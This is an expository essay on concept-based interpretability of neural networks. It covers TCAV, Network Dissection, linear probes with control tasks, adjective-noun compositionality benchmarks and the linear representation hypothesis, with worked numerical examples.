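Any two sets of pictures produce some vector, even if both sets are random, and that vector may get a high score by chance. For example, in a layer from which the network computes the zebra score linearly, the gradient is the same for every picture, so every vector scores either 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the vector's training, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time. They accept a concept only if a t-test shows that its scores differ significantly from 0.5, the average expected for directions unrelated to zebras. At one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" got a high score for zebras but failed this test. Among the concepts that passed, "striped"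 was consistently the most important. The method also linked "red" to fire engines and "female" to aprons, although neither concept was among the classifiers' labels.

Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV in an experiment where they knew roughly what the right answer was. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions with different shares of wrong captions. To find out whether a network relied on the picture or the caption, they removed the captions and checked whether it still classified the pictures correctly. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people tried to judge the same thing from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence a prediction, and were right only 52% of the time.

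TCAV provides some evidence on both of Freiesleben's conditions, coactivation and functional role. But the derivative describes the effect of a very small change, which may differ from the effect of removing the stripes component.

### Labels and formulas for single units

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, took the opposite route, starting from the network's individual units and looking for a concept to match each one. In a convolutional network, a unit computes an activation at every position in the picture, so its activations form a map. Bau and colleagues ran networks on pictures in which people had labelled regions, often pixel by pixel, with 1,197 concepts in all. For each unit they marked the places where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared the marked region $M$ with the region $L$ that carried a given label. Their measure of overlap, intersection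 over union, is

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|},$$

with both counts summed over the whole collection. If a unit marks 100 pixels, the label covers 200 and they share 12, the overlap is $12/288$, or about 0.042. That is enough to make the unit a detector for the concept, since the threshold was 0.04. The threshold is low partly because a unit marks so few pixels. If a label covers a tenth of all pixels, the overlap can't exceed about 0.05, even when every marked pixel lies inside the labelled region.

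Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units are special or whether any direction would match a concept equally well. They randomly rotated the activation space of a 256-unit layer, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of the old ones. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, although the rotated layer contained the same information. Directions that match a labelled concept are therefore uncommon, and the network's own units are much more likely than random directions to be among them. Concepts may still lie along other directions, which TCAV can find.

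A single label often describes a unit too crudely. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) searched for formulas that combine labels with AND, OR and NOT. In a network that classifies scenes, one unit's best single label was "bullring", with an overlap of 0.05. A formula with ten labels raised the overlap to 0.17 and showed that the unit responds to sports grounds in general, except football fields. Another unit fitted "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Across the layer's 512 units, the average overlap rose from 0.059 with one label to 0.099 with up to ten. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination and 31% to at least some unrelated things.

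Such a formula is compositional, but the analyst's search combines its terms outside the network. A unit that fits "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" might receive its input from earlier units for water, rivers and blue, or it might respond directly to the murky textures of ponds without using anything that represents blue. The formula fits equally well in both cases. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their explanations as causal proof that a network encodes a concept, and they leave open how concepts form between layers.

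The length of a formula also depends on the available labels. One unit's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" because the unit responded to vertical rails, which had no label. The higher overlap is expected, since a search that allows ten labels can still return a formula with one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) notes that the search may not find the best formula, because checking every candidate in Mu and Andreas's setting would take about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ operations.

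The formulas also cover only part of what philosophers mean by combination. AND is set intersection, which doesn't work for phrases such as "fake gun", and Mu and Andreas left relations such as "above" for later work. Their best evidence about the network itself comes from changing the pictures. The unit for water that isn't blue contributed to the prediction "swimming hole", and when they made the water blue, many networks switched to "grotto". Colour therefore affected the prediction, as expected from the formula, but this doesn't show that the networks combined a concept of water with a concept of blue.

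### How the examples, the layer and the position matter

The results of both methods depend on the pictures the analyst chooses. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, examined one scene classifier with two collections of labelled pictures, ADE20k and Pascal. They used each collection to label 123 units, and 60 got very different labels. One unit was labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. They also trained concept activation vectors for 32 concepts on each collection. The vectors detected their concepts reasonably well, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08 (−0.02 for "rock"), so they were nearly orthogonal.

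Two such different vectors can both detect rocks if the layer carries information about rocks along many directions. Both are then correct, though neither is the network's only direction for rocks. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) points out that the vector also depends on which random pictures the analyst happens to sample and on chance in the training of the classifier.

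Ramaswamy and colleagues also questioned whether networks use the concepts that appear in explanations. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors, all of which were harder to learn from a network's activations than bathrooms. A network that recognises bathrooms more easily than toilets probably doesn't recognise bathrooms by first recognising toilets.

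A vector can also track more than its label suggests. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) call a vector for "striped" entangled with "red" if red pictures extend further along it than pictures without red. A high score for stripes might then be due to red. When they applied this check to a skin-cancer classifier, they found that entanglement made some explanations uninterpretable and that the choice of pictures without the concept could substantially change a vector's meaning. Kim and colleagues had deliberately used the effect of this choice. In many of their experiments, they replaced the random pictures with dotted and meshed ones to get a vector for "striped rather than dotted or meshed".

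The position of the stripes in the example pictures can also affect the concept vector. A convolutional layer has separate activations for each part of the picture, and Kim and colleagues join these into one long vector. If the stripes are always on the left, the resulting concept vector can represent stripes on the left. Nicolson and colleagues confirmed this with artificial pictures in which they controlled the position, colour, shape and texture of every object.

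A further problem is that each layer has its own vector for stripes. Suppose $f$ is the computation that turns the activation $a_1$ in one layer into the activation $a_2$ in a later one. Nicolson and colleagues call two concept vectors consistent if, for every input,

$$f(a_1 + v_1) = a_2 + v_2.$$

Adding $v_1$ in the earlier layer would then have the same effect as adding $v_2$ in the later one. This fails in practice because the computations between layers aren't linear. For instance, a common step replaces negative numbers with 0. If an entry of $a_1$ is 2 and $v_1$ adds 1 to it, the result after this step rises from 2 to 3. If the entry is −3, adding 1 gives −2, and the result stays 0. No fixed $v_2$ can match both changes. A single vector therefore can't be the concept of stripes throughout the network, though the network may still have such a concept in some sense. Nicolson and colleagues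 recommend testing several layers.

### Concepts that are missing from the picture

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts, such as "black throat" and "hooked beak", and then predicts the class from this list alone. If it classifies a bird as a pelican, people can see which concepts contributed. But people have to label the concepts in every training picture, which is expensive. The post-hoc concept bottleneck model is cheaper. It takes an already trained network and uses concept activation vectors to score the concepts.

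Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested the version that requires fewer resources on about 11,800 pictures of 200 kinds of bird, labelled for 112 concepts. For each test picture, they ranked the concepts by their contribution to the prediction, calculated as each concept's score multiplied by its weight for the predicted class. The top-ranked concept was present in 49% of the test pictures, and in 55% of those the model classified correctly. For one picture of an American redstart, a bird with a black throat, the top-ranked concept was "white throat".

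This result may overstate the problem. A concept can rank high because its score and weight are both negative, so its absence counts in favour of the class. For example, the lack of a white throat is a reasonable ground for calling a bird a redstart. When Aysel and colleagues ranked the concepts by score alone, the top one was present in 84% of the pictures. So the vectors detected concepts fairly well, and much of the problem came from presenting a large contribution as evidence that the concept was present.

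The results on location are harder to explain away. Aysel and colleagues mapped where each top-ranked concept was active in a picture, then marked the twelfth of the picture where it was strongest. The centre of the relevant body part fell inside this area 13% of the time, compared with about 8% for an area placed at random. Even when they marked half the picture, the area missed the centre 41% of the time. One map for "grey leg" covered the bird's entire body. Parts of a bird usually appear together, so a vector for grey legs can do well on its training pictures by detecting the kind of bird that has them. The study tested post-hoc bottleneck models rather than TCAV scores, but the vectors come from the same procedure.

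### Räz and Boge on whether networks have concepts

In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (2023), the philosopher Tim Räz cautiously accepts that networks can learn concepts. Räz treats concepts as abilities that don't require consciousness or mental states. On this view, a network has a concept's extension if its activations sort inputs correctly, and it has some of the concept's meaning if it also represents inferential relations, such as that cats are animals and usually have fur. Räz finds evidence for such relations in a network that Bau and colleagues studied. The network developed a unit for aeroplanes while learning to classify airfields and hangars, without being given "aeroplane" as a label.

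Räz is more sceptical about the methods for identifying these concepts, because they all rely on examples, which don't determine a concept's meaning. Network Dissection can only choose the best label from a fixed list, and even that label may be wrong. People who inspect the pictures themselves can also be wrong, since they may see an aeroplane where the network is responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. TCAV does somewhat better because the analyst can add examples that separate the two possibilities, such as shiny tubes that aren't aeroplanes, but there are always further possibilities. Räz recommends checking whether independent methods detect the same concept, and testing the methods on artificial pictures with known properties, as Nicolson and colleagues later did.

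In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (2024), Florian Boge denies that present networks have concepts. His account of concepts is modest enough that some animals have them, but it requires that concepts can be combined. In an example from Elisabeth Camp, a dog treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and always treats a third dog as a threat. The first dog seems able to pair its representation of an individual with different representations of what that individual is like. Boge also requires that concepts be open to revision, as when a biology student connects GENE with more and more other concepts.

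According to Boge, networks have only "functional concept proxies". Part of a network is such a proxy if it plays the same causal role as a concept in a certain set of tasks but fails to do so in some task outside that set. Boge's main example is a network that generates pictures. When Bau and colleagues switched off the units that matched trees, the network drew fewer trees, so those units played the role of a concept of trees in that task. But other units in such networks produced greyish-violet smudges. A person would never learn to treat smudges, like beds, as typical of a bedroom. If the network treats the two alike, Boge argues, it has probably learned correlations between patterns of pixels, and neither beds nor smudges mean anything to it.

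The smudges are weak evidence for this conclusion. Someone drawing a bedroom with a leaking pen would also smudge the bed, and nobody would infer that they lack the concept BED. The researchers improved the pictures by switching off the units that caused the smudges. If the beds remain intact, the units for beds didn't depend on the units for smudges. Boge's requirement that concepts must connect with one another is more important, and the methods described here barely test it. TCAV measures how stripes affect the score of one class at a time, so a vector could get a perfect score for zebras and be useless for curtains. It doesn't test whether a direction for stripes combines with one for horses or curtains as STRIPED combines with HORSE and CURTAIN.

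### Concept-based explanation by 2026

Newer methods depend less on human labels. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) builds formulas like Mu and Andreas's from regions that another model has labelled. Users can add or remove concepts, which helps with Räz's worry about fixed lists, but errors in the other model's labels can affect the explanation. Other methods use an algorithm to find the concepts, and some also require that the concepts combine by addition.

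*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) describes all these approaches in the same terms. It defines a concept as a function that gives every input a number between 0 and 1, the same form as the characteristic functions of fuzzy set theory. In TCAV and Network Dissection, the analyst specifies the function and looks for something in the network that matches it. In a bottleneck model, the classifier computes its predictions from such functions. In concept discovery, an encoder extracts concepts from a layer's activations, and a decoder estimates the original activations from them.

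For discovered concepts, Kůr and colleagues prove that

$$\text{completeness error} \le \text{fidelity error} \le K \times \text{reconstruction error}.$$

The reconstruction error measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the originals. The fidelity error measures how much the network's output changes when the rebuilt activations replace the originals. The completeness error is the lowest possible error in predicting the output from the concepts, and $K$ limits how much a change in the activations can change the output. Concepts that rebuild the activations well therefore contain nearly all the information needed to predict the network's output.

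The guarantee doesn't depend on what the concepts mean. An encoder that copied every activation would have zero error, and its "concepts" would be the network's original units. People still have to name the discovered concepts, usually by looking at the pictures and regions where they are most active, so Räz's objection to identifying concepts from examples also applies to them.

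## What a probe shows about red cars and small elephants

A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. Knowing that cars are vehicles and elephants are animals isn't enough to draw the right conclusion in both cases, because "red" and "small" combine with nouns in different ways. Researchers can therefore use such inferences to test whether a language model combines concepts in the philosophers' sense. They can ask the model directly, or they can look for the answer in its activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from activation vectors.

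Bertolini, Weeds and Weir (2022), in *Testing Large Language Models on Compositionality and Inference with Phrase-Level Adjective-Noun Entailment*, built a benchmark of about 1.9 million such inferences, called PLANE. A fixed rule supplies the answers:

| Form of the inference | red car | small elephant | fake gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a car / an elephant / a gun | yes | yes | no |
| It is a vehicle / an animal / a weapon | yes | yes | no |
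| It is a red vehicle / a small animal / a fake weapon | yes | no | yes |

"Red" represents the intersective adjectives here and "small" the subsective ones. "Fake" represents a class that PLANE calls intensional, which also includes "alleged".

### How a linear probe works

Researchers train a linear probe in the same way as the classifier behind a concept activation vector. To find out whether a model's tenth layer contains PLANE's answers, a researcher would record that layer's activation vector $a$ for thousands of items, such as "a small elephant is a small animal", and fit the probe to the correct answers. The probe calculates $w \cdot a + b$ and predicts "yes" if the result is positive. Training adjusts only the weights $w$, which give the probe's direction, and the number $b$, leaving the language model unchanged. The researcher would then test the probe on new items.

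If the probe beats chance on these, the layer contains something that correlates with the answers, but the model may not use it, just as it may not use the vector for stripes.

### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed because of what it learned in its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that assign one of 45 parts of speech to each word in a sentence, using activations from an early language model called ELMo. Such a probe could simply identify the word and memorise its usual label. To measure how easily a probe can do this, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it occurred. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task:

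| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the small neural network can memorise nearly any set of labels, so its success reveals little about how ELMo represents grammar. The linear probe is better evidence, although it also memorised a good deal. Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

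A control task tests only for the shortcut it was designed around. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that in Hewitt and Liang's control task a word such as "love" is always a noun or always a verb, so the best possible solver simply memorises each word's label, which isn't true of real language. Researchers have since adapted control tasks to other shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The probes still did clearly better than this control, so they had detected more than position.

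### Whether the model uses the information

Removing information from a model can show whether the model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed the directions it used from the activations. They repeated this with new probes until none did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label, then checked how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

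| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction before (%) | After removing the property (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could detect the start of a phrase from BERT's final activations much more accurately than the 59% it would get by always guessing the same answer. Removing this information from those activations didn't harm BERT's word predictions, but earlier layers may already have used it. To remove information about grammatical relations between words, they had to remove 738 directions, and word-prediction accuracy fell to 7%. Removing 738 random directions reduced it to 12%, so most of the drop had little to do with grammar.

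Researchers can also change information instead of deleting it, and see whether the output changes to match. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tried this with years of birth in the language model Llama-2-7B. They gave it a person's name followed by "was born in 19" and recorded the activation vector at the name. If a direction represents the year of birth, we can take the vector for someone born in the 1920s and replace its component along that direction with the component for someone born in the 1980s. The model should then predict 8 as the next digit rather than 2.

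An ordinary least-squares probe, which fits its training data as closely as it can, read the years of birth very accurately, with an error of 0.07 on a scale where always guessing the average scores 1. But swapping components along its direction left the error in the predicted decade unchanged at 13.7. A second probe, with a penalty on large weights, read the years less accurately, with an error of 0.25, but swapping along its direction reduced the decade error to 7.1. Swapping along a direction optimised specifically for that purpose reduced it to 6.4.

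The explanation lies in how such a probe sets its weights. After splitting the activations into uncorrelated components, the weight on each one is

$$w = \frac{c}{s^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $c$ is the component's covariance with the year of birth, $s^2$ is its variance, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $n$ is the number of examples. Suppose one component hardly varies ($s^2 = 0.0001$) and has a covariance of 0.001 purely by chance, while another varies a lot ($s^2 = 4$) and has a genuine covariance of 1. Without a penalty, their weights are 10 and 0.25, so the probe's direction is almost entirely noise. If $\lambda/n$ is 0.1, the weights become 0.01 and 0.24.

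Emneby and colleagues measured reading accuracy on the same data they used to fit the probes, which overstates the first probe's accuracy. However, they found the same problem in a small transformer for which they could use every possible input up to a certain length. A swap can therefore fail because of the probe, even when the model does use a direction for the property. Probes for more abstract properties have similar problems. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found that the sparse-autoencoder features most aligned with a truthfulness probe overlapped by only about 12% with those that most affected the model's answers.

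### Asking the model and probing it

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compared prompting with an analysis of activations on PLANE and two other tasks. They used four model families, LLaMA-2, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 2. From each they took a base model, a version trained to follow instructions, and a larger model. When they prompted the twelve models, the results were erratic:

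| Task | Example | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| AddOne | Does "the runner set a new record" imply "the runner set a record"? | 12.6 to 78.5 (weighted F1) |
| PLANE | Is a small elephant a small animal? | 33.3 to 42.7 (weighted F1) |
| COMPCOMB | Is "trenchcoat" or "turncoat" closer in meaning to "coat"? | 45.2 to 95.6 (accuracy, %) |

Larger models and instruction-tuned models often did worse. On AddOne, the smaller LLaMA-2 model fell from 78.0 to 18.0 after instruction tuning.

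Dhar and colleagues also trained linear probes on every fifth layer to predict the correct answers for AddOne and PLANE. For COMPCOMB, which has only 45 items, they checked whether the vector for "coat" had a higher cosine similarity with "trenchcoat" than with "turncoat". These methods did better than chance across models and layers, and their results varied much less between versions of a model than the prompting results did. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models reliably encode compositional structure but often fail to apply it.

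A model can encode information without using it. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, describe a transformer trained on a task that required it to recombine hidden variables. The variables could be decoded from its activations, but the model didn't use them on unfamiliar combinations and failed. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no causal test, so their results don't show whether the models use what the probes found. Their models also all date from 2023 or 2024 and have at most 14 billion parameters, so the low scores are weak evidence about current models.

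The PLANE scores from prompting have a simpler explanation too. Five of the twelve are exactly 33.33, which is what a model gets by giving the same answer to every question when half the correct answers are "yes". The score is the average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no". F1 for "yes" is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of questions with the correct answer "yes" that it answers "yes"). A model that always answers "yes" has a precision of ½ and a recall of 1, so its F1 for "yes" is ⅔. Its F1 for "no" is 0, so the average is ⅓. These models may have been biased toward one answer, which would hide any information they had about adjectives.

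PLANE also marks some sensible answers as wrong. A small mouse is a small animal, but PLANE's answer is "no", because the inference depends on what we know about mice and not on the form of the phrase. In *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024) note that tasks like this may be ill-defined, because the same adjective can support different inferences with different nouns. A fake dollar bill is typically not a dollar bill, but a fake watch is typically a watch.

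### How a probe could succeed without composition

A probe can't solve PLANE by memorising which adjective-noun pairs get which answer, because the correct answer for "small elephant" is "yes" for two forms of the inference and "no" for the third. The sizes of the training and test sets that Dhar and colleagues report match those of Hugging Face's *PLANE Out-of-Distribution Sets*, in which the training and test items share no adjectives or nouns. If they used these sets, none of the test pairs were in the probes' training data.

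But in PLANE, the class of the adjective and the form of the inference always determine the answer, whatever the noun is. Bertolini and colleagues noticed this when they trained BERT on PLANE and tested it on new combinations of familiar words, and they called the task trivial. When they tested it on entirely new words, BERT still got 85% right, apparently with some help from word fragments that occurred in both the training and test sets.

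A linear probe could do well by adding a score for the adjective's class to a score for the form of the inference. Let the class contribute 2 for "red", 0 for "small" and −2 for "fake". Let the form contribute −1 if the conclusion repeats the adjective, as in "a small animal", and 1 otherwise. The totals are:

| Conclusion | red | small | fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the adjective | 3 | 1 | −1 |
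| With the adjective | 1 | −1 | −3 |

If a positive total means "yes", this gives the right answer every time except for "a fake gun is a fake weapon". No choice of scores can get all the answers right. The totals for "a small elephant is an elephant" and "a fake gun is a fake weapon" would both have to be positive, and those for "a small elephant is a small animal" and "a fake gun is a gun" would both have to be negative. But the two pairs of totals have the same sum, because each pair includes the scores for both classes and both forms once.

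A linear probe with a perfect score would therefore show that the model had done more than store the adjective's class and the form of the inference separately, but a score that is merely above chance doesn't show this. A model that recognises that "alleged" belongs with "fake" has learned something about the meaning of single words. The claim that the models encode compositional structure needs stronger evidence.

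### Combinations that would test composition

A better test would use questions whose answers depend on the adjective and the noun together. Size adjectives work well if we judge the answers by what is true of animals rather than by PLANE's rule:

| | mouse | elephant |
|---|---|---|
| small | a small mouse is a small animal | a small elephant is not a small animal |
| large | a large mouse is not a large animal | a large elephant is a large animal |

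Here each adjective and each noun gets "yes" once and "no" once, so the answer can't be predicted from either word alone or from any sum of separate scores for the two. The training items should include every word with both answers but hold out some pairs, such as "small elephant", for testing. If the probe classifies the held-out pairs correctly, researchers could swap the component along the probe's direction between "small elephant" and "small mouse" and see whether the model's answer changes.

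Ross and colleagues collected suitable phrases while studying a different question, whether a thing described by an adjective and a noun is still an example of the noun. Most homemade things are, but a homemade cat may not be a cat. They asked people about 798 pairs, 180 of which never occur in a large collection of web text. They then measured how far models' answers differed from the spread of human answers, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The best model, Llama 3 70B Instruct, scored 0.17.

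A model may handle even a new adjective-noun pair without combining the words' meanings. It might infer that a counterfeit scarf is a scarf because a counterfeit watch is a watch. In *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?*, Ross, Davidson and Kim (2025) built a program that answers only by such analogies. It did well on many pairs, but on those absent from the web text its best score was 0.25, against 0.17 for Llama (lower is better). They conclude that Llama probably combines meanings to some extent. This evidence comes from Llama's answers, so it doesn't show how the activations represent the phrases.

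### Vectors that drive a task and vectors that stay the same

Even when a vector affects a model's output, it may not represent a concept stably. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) studies seven relations between words, such as being opposites, in four language models. The paper calls these relations concepts, in the interpretability sense of something a prompt can illustrate. It presents each relation in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions involving another language, and multiple choice.

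They looked for two kinds of attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between tokens. To find the heads that cause the model to perform a task, they scrambled the examples in a prompt, inserted one head's activation from intact prompts, and measured how much more likely the right answer became. The sum of the most effective heads' outputs is a function vector. To find the heads that represent a relation consistently, they looked for outputs that were similar whenever two prompts illustrated the same relation, even in different formats. They call the sum of those outputs a concept vector, which is different from a concept activation vector.

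The two methods selected almost entirely different heads, and their top five heads did not overlap in any of the models. Function vectors for the same relation were also nearly orthogonal when one came from open questions and the other from multiple-choice questions.

The difference shows up in steering, which means adding a vector to the activations to change the output. In one test, a prompt mixed examples of opposites with translations into French and ended with "salty". Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B most often began the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. These are the largest increases after adding a vector for opposites:

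| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open questions involving French | "su", the start of a French word, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector carried the format along with the relation, while the concept vector produced the English opposite each time. But concept vectors usually had smaller effects than function vectors when the formats matched, and little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the heads behind concept vectors may detect a relation that other heads then apply, or may be a backup that the model rarely needs.

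## Gender and animal kinds as directions in a language model

The best-known early evidence that concepts, in the interpretability sense, are directions also came from relations between words. In 2013 Tomáš Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig reported that in a space of word vectors "queen" differs from "king" in much the same way as "woman" differs from "man". Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" should therefore give a vector close to "queen".

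The usual version of this test excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers, and Tal Linzen showed in 2016 that the result depends partly on this exclusion. Suppose the vectors are (1, 1) for "man", (1, 2) for "woman", (5, 1) for "king" and (5, 4) for "queen". The calculation gives (5, 2), which is closer to "king" than to "queen", so the answer is "queen" only if "king" is excluded. The test would fail without the exclusion even though the difference between "man" and "woman", (0, 1), has the same direction as the difference between "king" and "queen", (0, 3), because their lengths differ. With the exclusion, the test can succeed merely because "queen" is the nearest word to "king".

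Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) point out in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* that steering methods use similar arithmetic. Many of these methods subtract the average activation for one set of prompts from the average for another and add the difference to the model's activations.

### A definition based on pairs of words

Researchers who say that a model represents gender linearly may mean that the two words in pairs such as "king" and "queen" always differ in the same direction, that a linear probe can detect gender, or that adding a vector can change it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows how these claims are related.

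A concept here is a variable that depends on the text so far and influences the next word, such as whether that word is male or female. Counterfactual pairs specify the concept. These are pairs of words that differ only in the value of the variable, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". Two concepts are causally separable if either can change while the other stays the same. Gender and language are causally separable because English and French have words for all four combinations: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine".

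The definition applies to the last step of a language model, which involves two kinds of vector. The embedding $\lambda(x)$ represents the text so far, and each word $y$ in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector $\gamma(y)$. The probability of a word is proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y))$, so

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = \lambda(x) \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

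If the differences for all the counterfactual pairs point in the same direction, that direction works as a linear probe. Its inner product with $\lambda(x)$ gives the log-odds of the female word over the male one, up to a positive factor that depends on the pair. A direction based on counterfactual pairs also avoids picking up correlated information, which an ordinary probe might do. For example, if most French texts in the ordinary probe's training data were about men, the probe might partly detect French.

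We steer the model by adding a vector to $\lambda(x)$. To change gender and nothing else, this vector must have a positive inner product with the gender direction and a zero inner product with the direction for every causally separable concept.

### Why the ordinary inner product is arbitrary

Take a model with four words and two-dimensional vectors: "king" (0, 0), "queen" (2, 0), "roi" (2, 2) and "reine" (4, 2). The gender difference is (2, 0) in both languages, and the French difference is (2, 2) for both genders. If the embedding for "Long live the" is (−1, −1), its inner products with the four words are 0, −2, −4 and −6. The table gives the resulting probabilities, before and after adding two different steering vectors:

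| Word | No steering (%) | Adding (2, 0) (%) | Adding (2, −2) (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | 86.5 | 6.0 | 11.7 |
| queen | 11.7 | 44.0 | 86.5 |
| roi | 1.6 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| reine | 0.2 | 44.0 | 1.6 |

Adding either vector raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 4. But adding the gender difference also raises the probability of a French word from about 2% to 50%. Adding (2, −2) leaves that probability at 2% because the vector is orthogonal to the French difference.

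The gender and French differences have a cosine of 0.71, although the two concepts vary independently. This number has no bearing on the model's predictions. Suppose we replace every word vector $(x, y)$ with $(x - y,\, y)$ and every embedding $(p, q)$ with $(p,\, p + q)$. All the inner products between embeddings and words stay the same, since

$$p(x - y) + (p + q)y = px + qy,$$

so the probabilities don't change either. But the French difference is now (0, 2), and its cosine with the gender difference is 0. Training depends on the vectors only through the probabilities, so it gives no reason to prefer one version to the other.

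Park and colleagues therefore look for an inner product that makes causally separable concepts orthogonal, which they call a causal inner product. They assume that learning one concept's value for a random word from the vocabulary says little about the value of a separable concept. For example, knowing that a word is French doesn't help us guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. They derive the formula

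$$\langle u, v \rangle_C = u^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, v,$$

where the covariance matrix $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ records how the entries of the word vectors vary together. For the four words above,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma) = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the gender difference (2, 0) by the inverse gives (2, −2), the vector that changed gender without changing the language. The ordinary inner product of (2, −2) with the French difference (2, 2) is 4 − 4 = 0, so the causal inner product of gender and French is 0.

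Their assumptions also allow other inner products, and they chose this one for simplicity. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. If the two versions of the four-word model count as the same, the cosine of 0.71 has no meaning. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) replaces ordinary geometry with one based on how much the predicted probabilities differ, and reports more controllable steering.

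### Tests on 27 concepts

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts on LLaMA-2-7B, including gender, verb endings, capitalisation and pairs of languages. For each pair of words, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked whether the left-out pair differed in that direction. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the left-out pairs matched the direction much better than random pairs of words did. The directions for most concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, though those for related concepts, such as different verb endings, were not.

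The direction from French to Spanish also separated Wikipedia passages in the two languages, while the gender direction did not. The steering test used contexts such as "Long live the". Adding the gender vector raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" but did not change the log-odds of "King" over "king". With enough steering, "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five.

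These results support a limited kind of recombination, since the model can change a word's gender while keeping its capitalisation. But the vocabulary already contains all the resulting words, and the method applies only to the final layer. The method also needs suitable pairs of words. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) objects that no pair corresponds to truthfulness, and that one pair may fit several concepts. "King" and "queen", for example, differ in gender and are also different chess pieces.

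### A vector for "animal"

The concept "animal" also lacks natural word pairs, because no word is the non-animal counterpart of "dog". *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the definition to such concepts. Adding the vector for "animal" should make animal words more likely without changing their probabilities relative to one another.

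Every animal word must therefore have the same inner product with the "animal" vector, or adding the vector would favour some animals over others. An ideal vector of this kind measures membership, not typicality, so a guppy would be exactly as much a fish as a cod. Park and colleagues expect the inner products in a real model to vary a little around a common value. They use this value to give the vector a length, which lets them add and subtract concepts.

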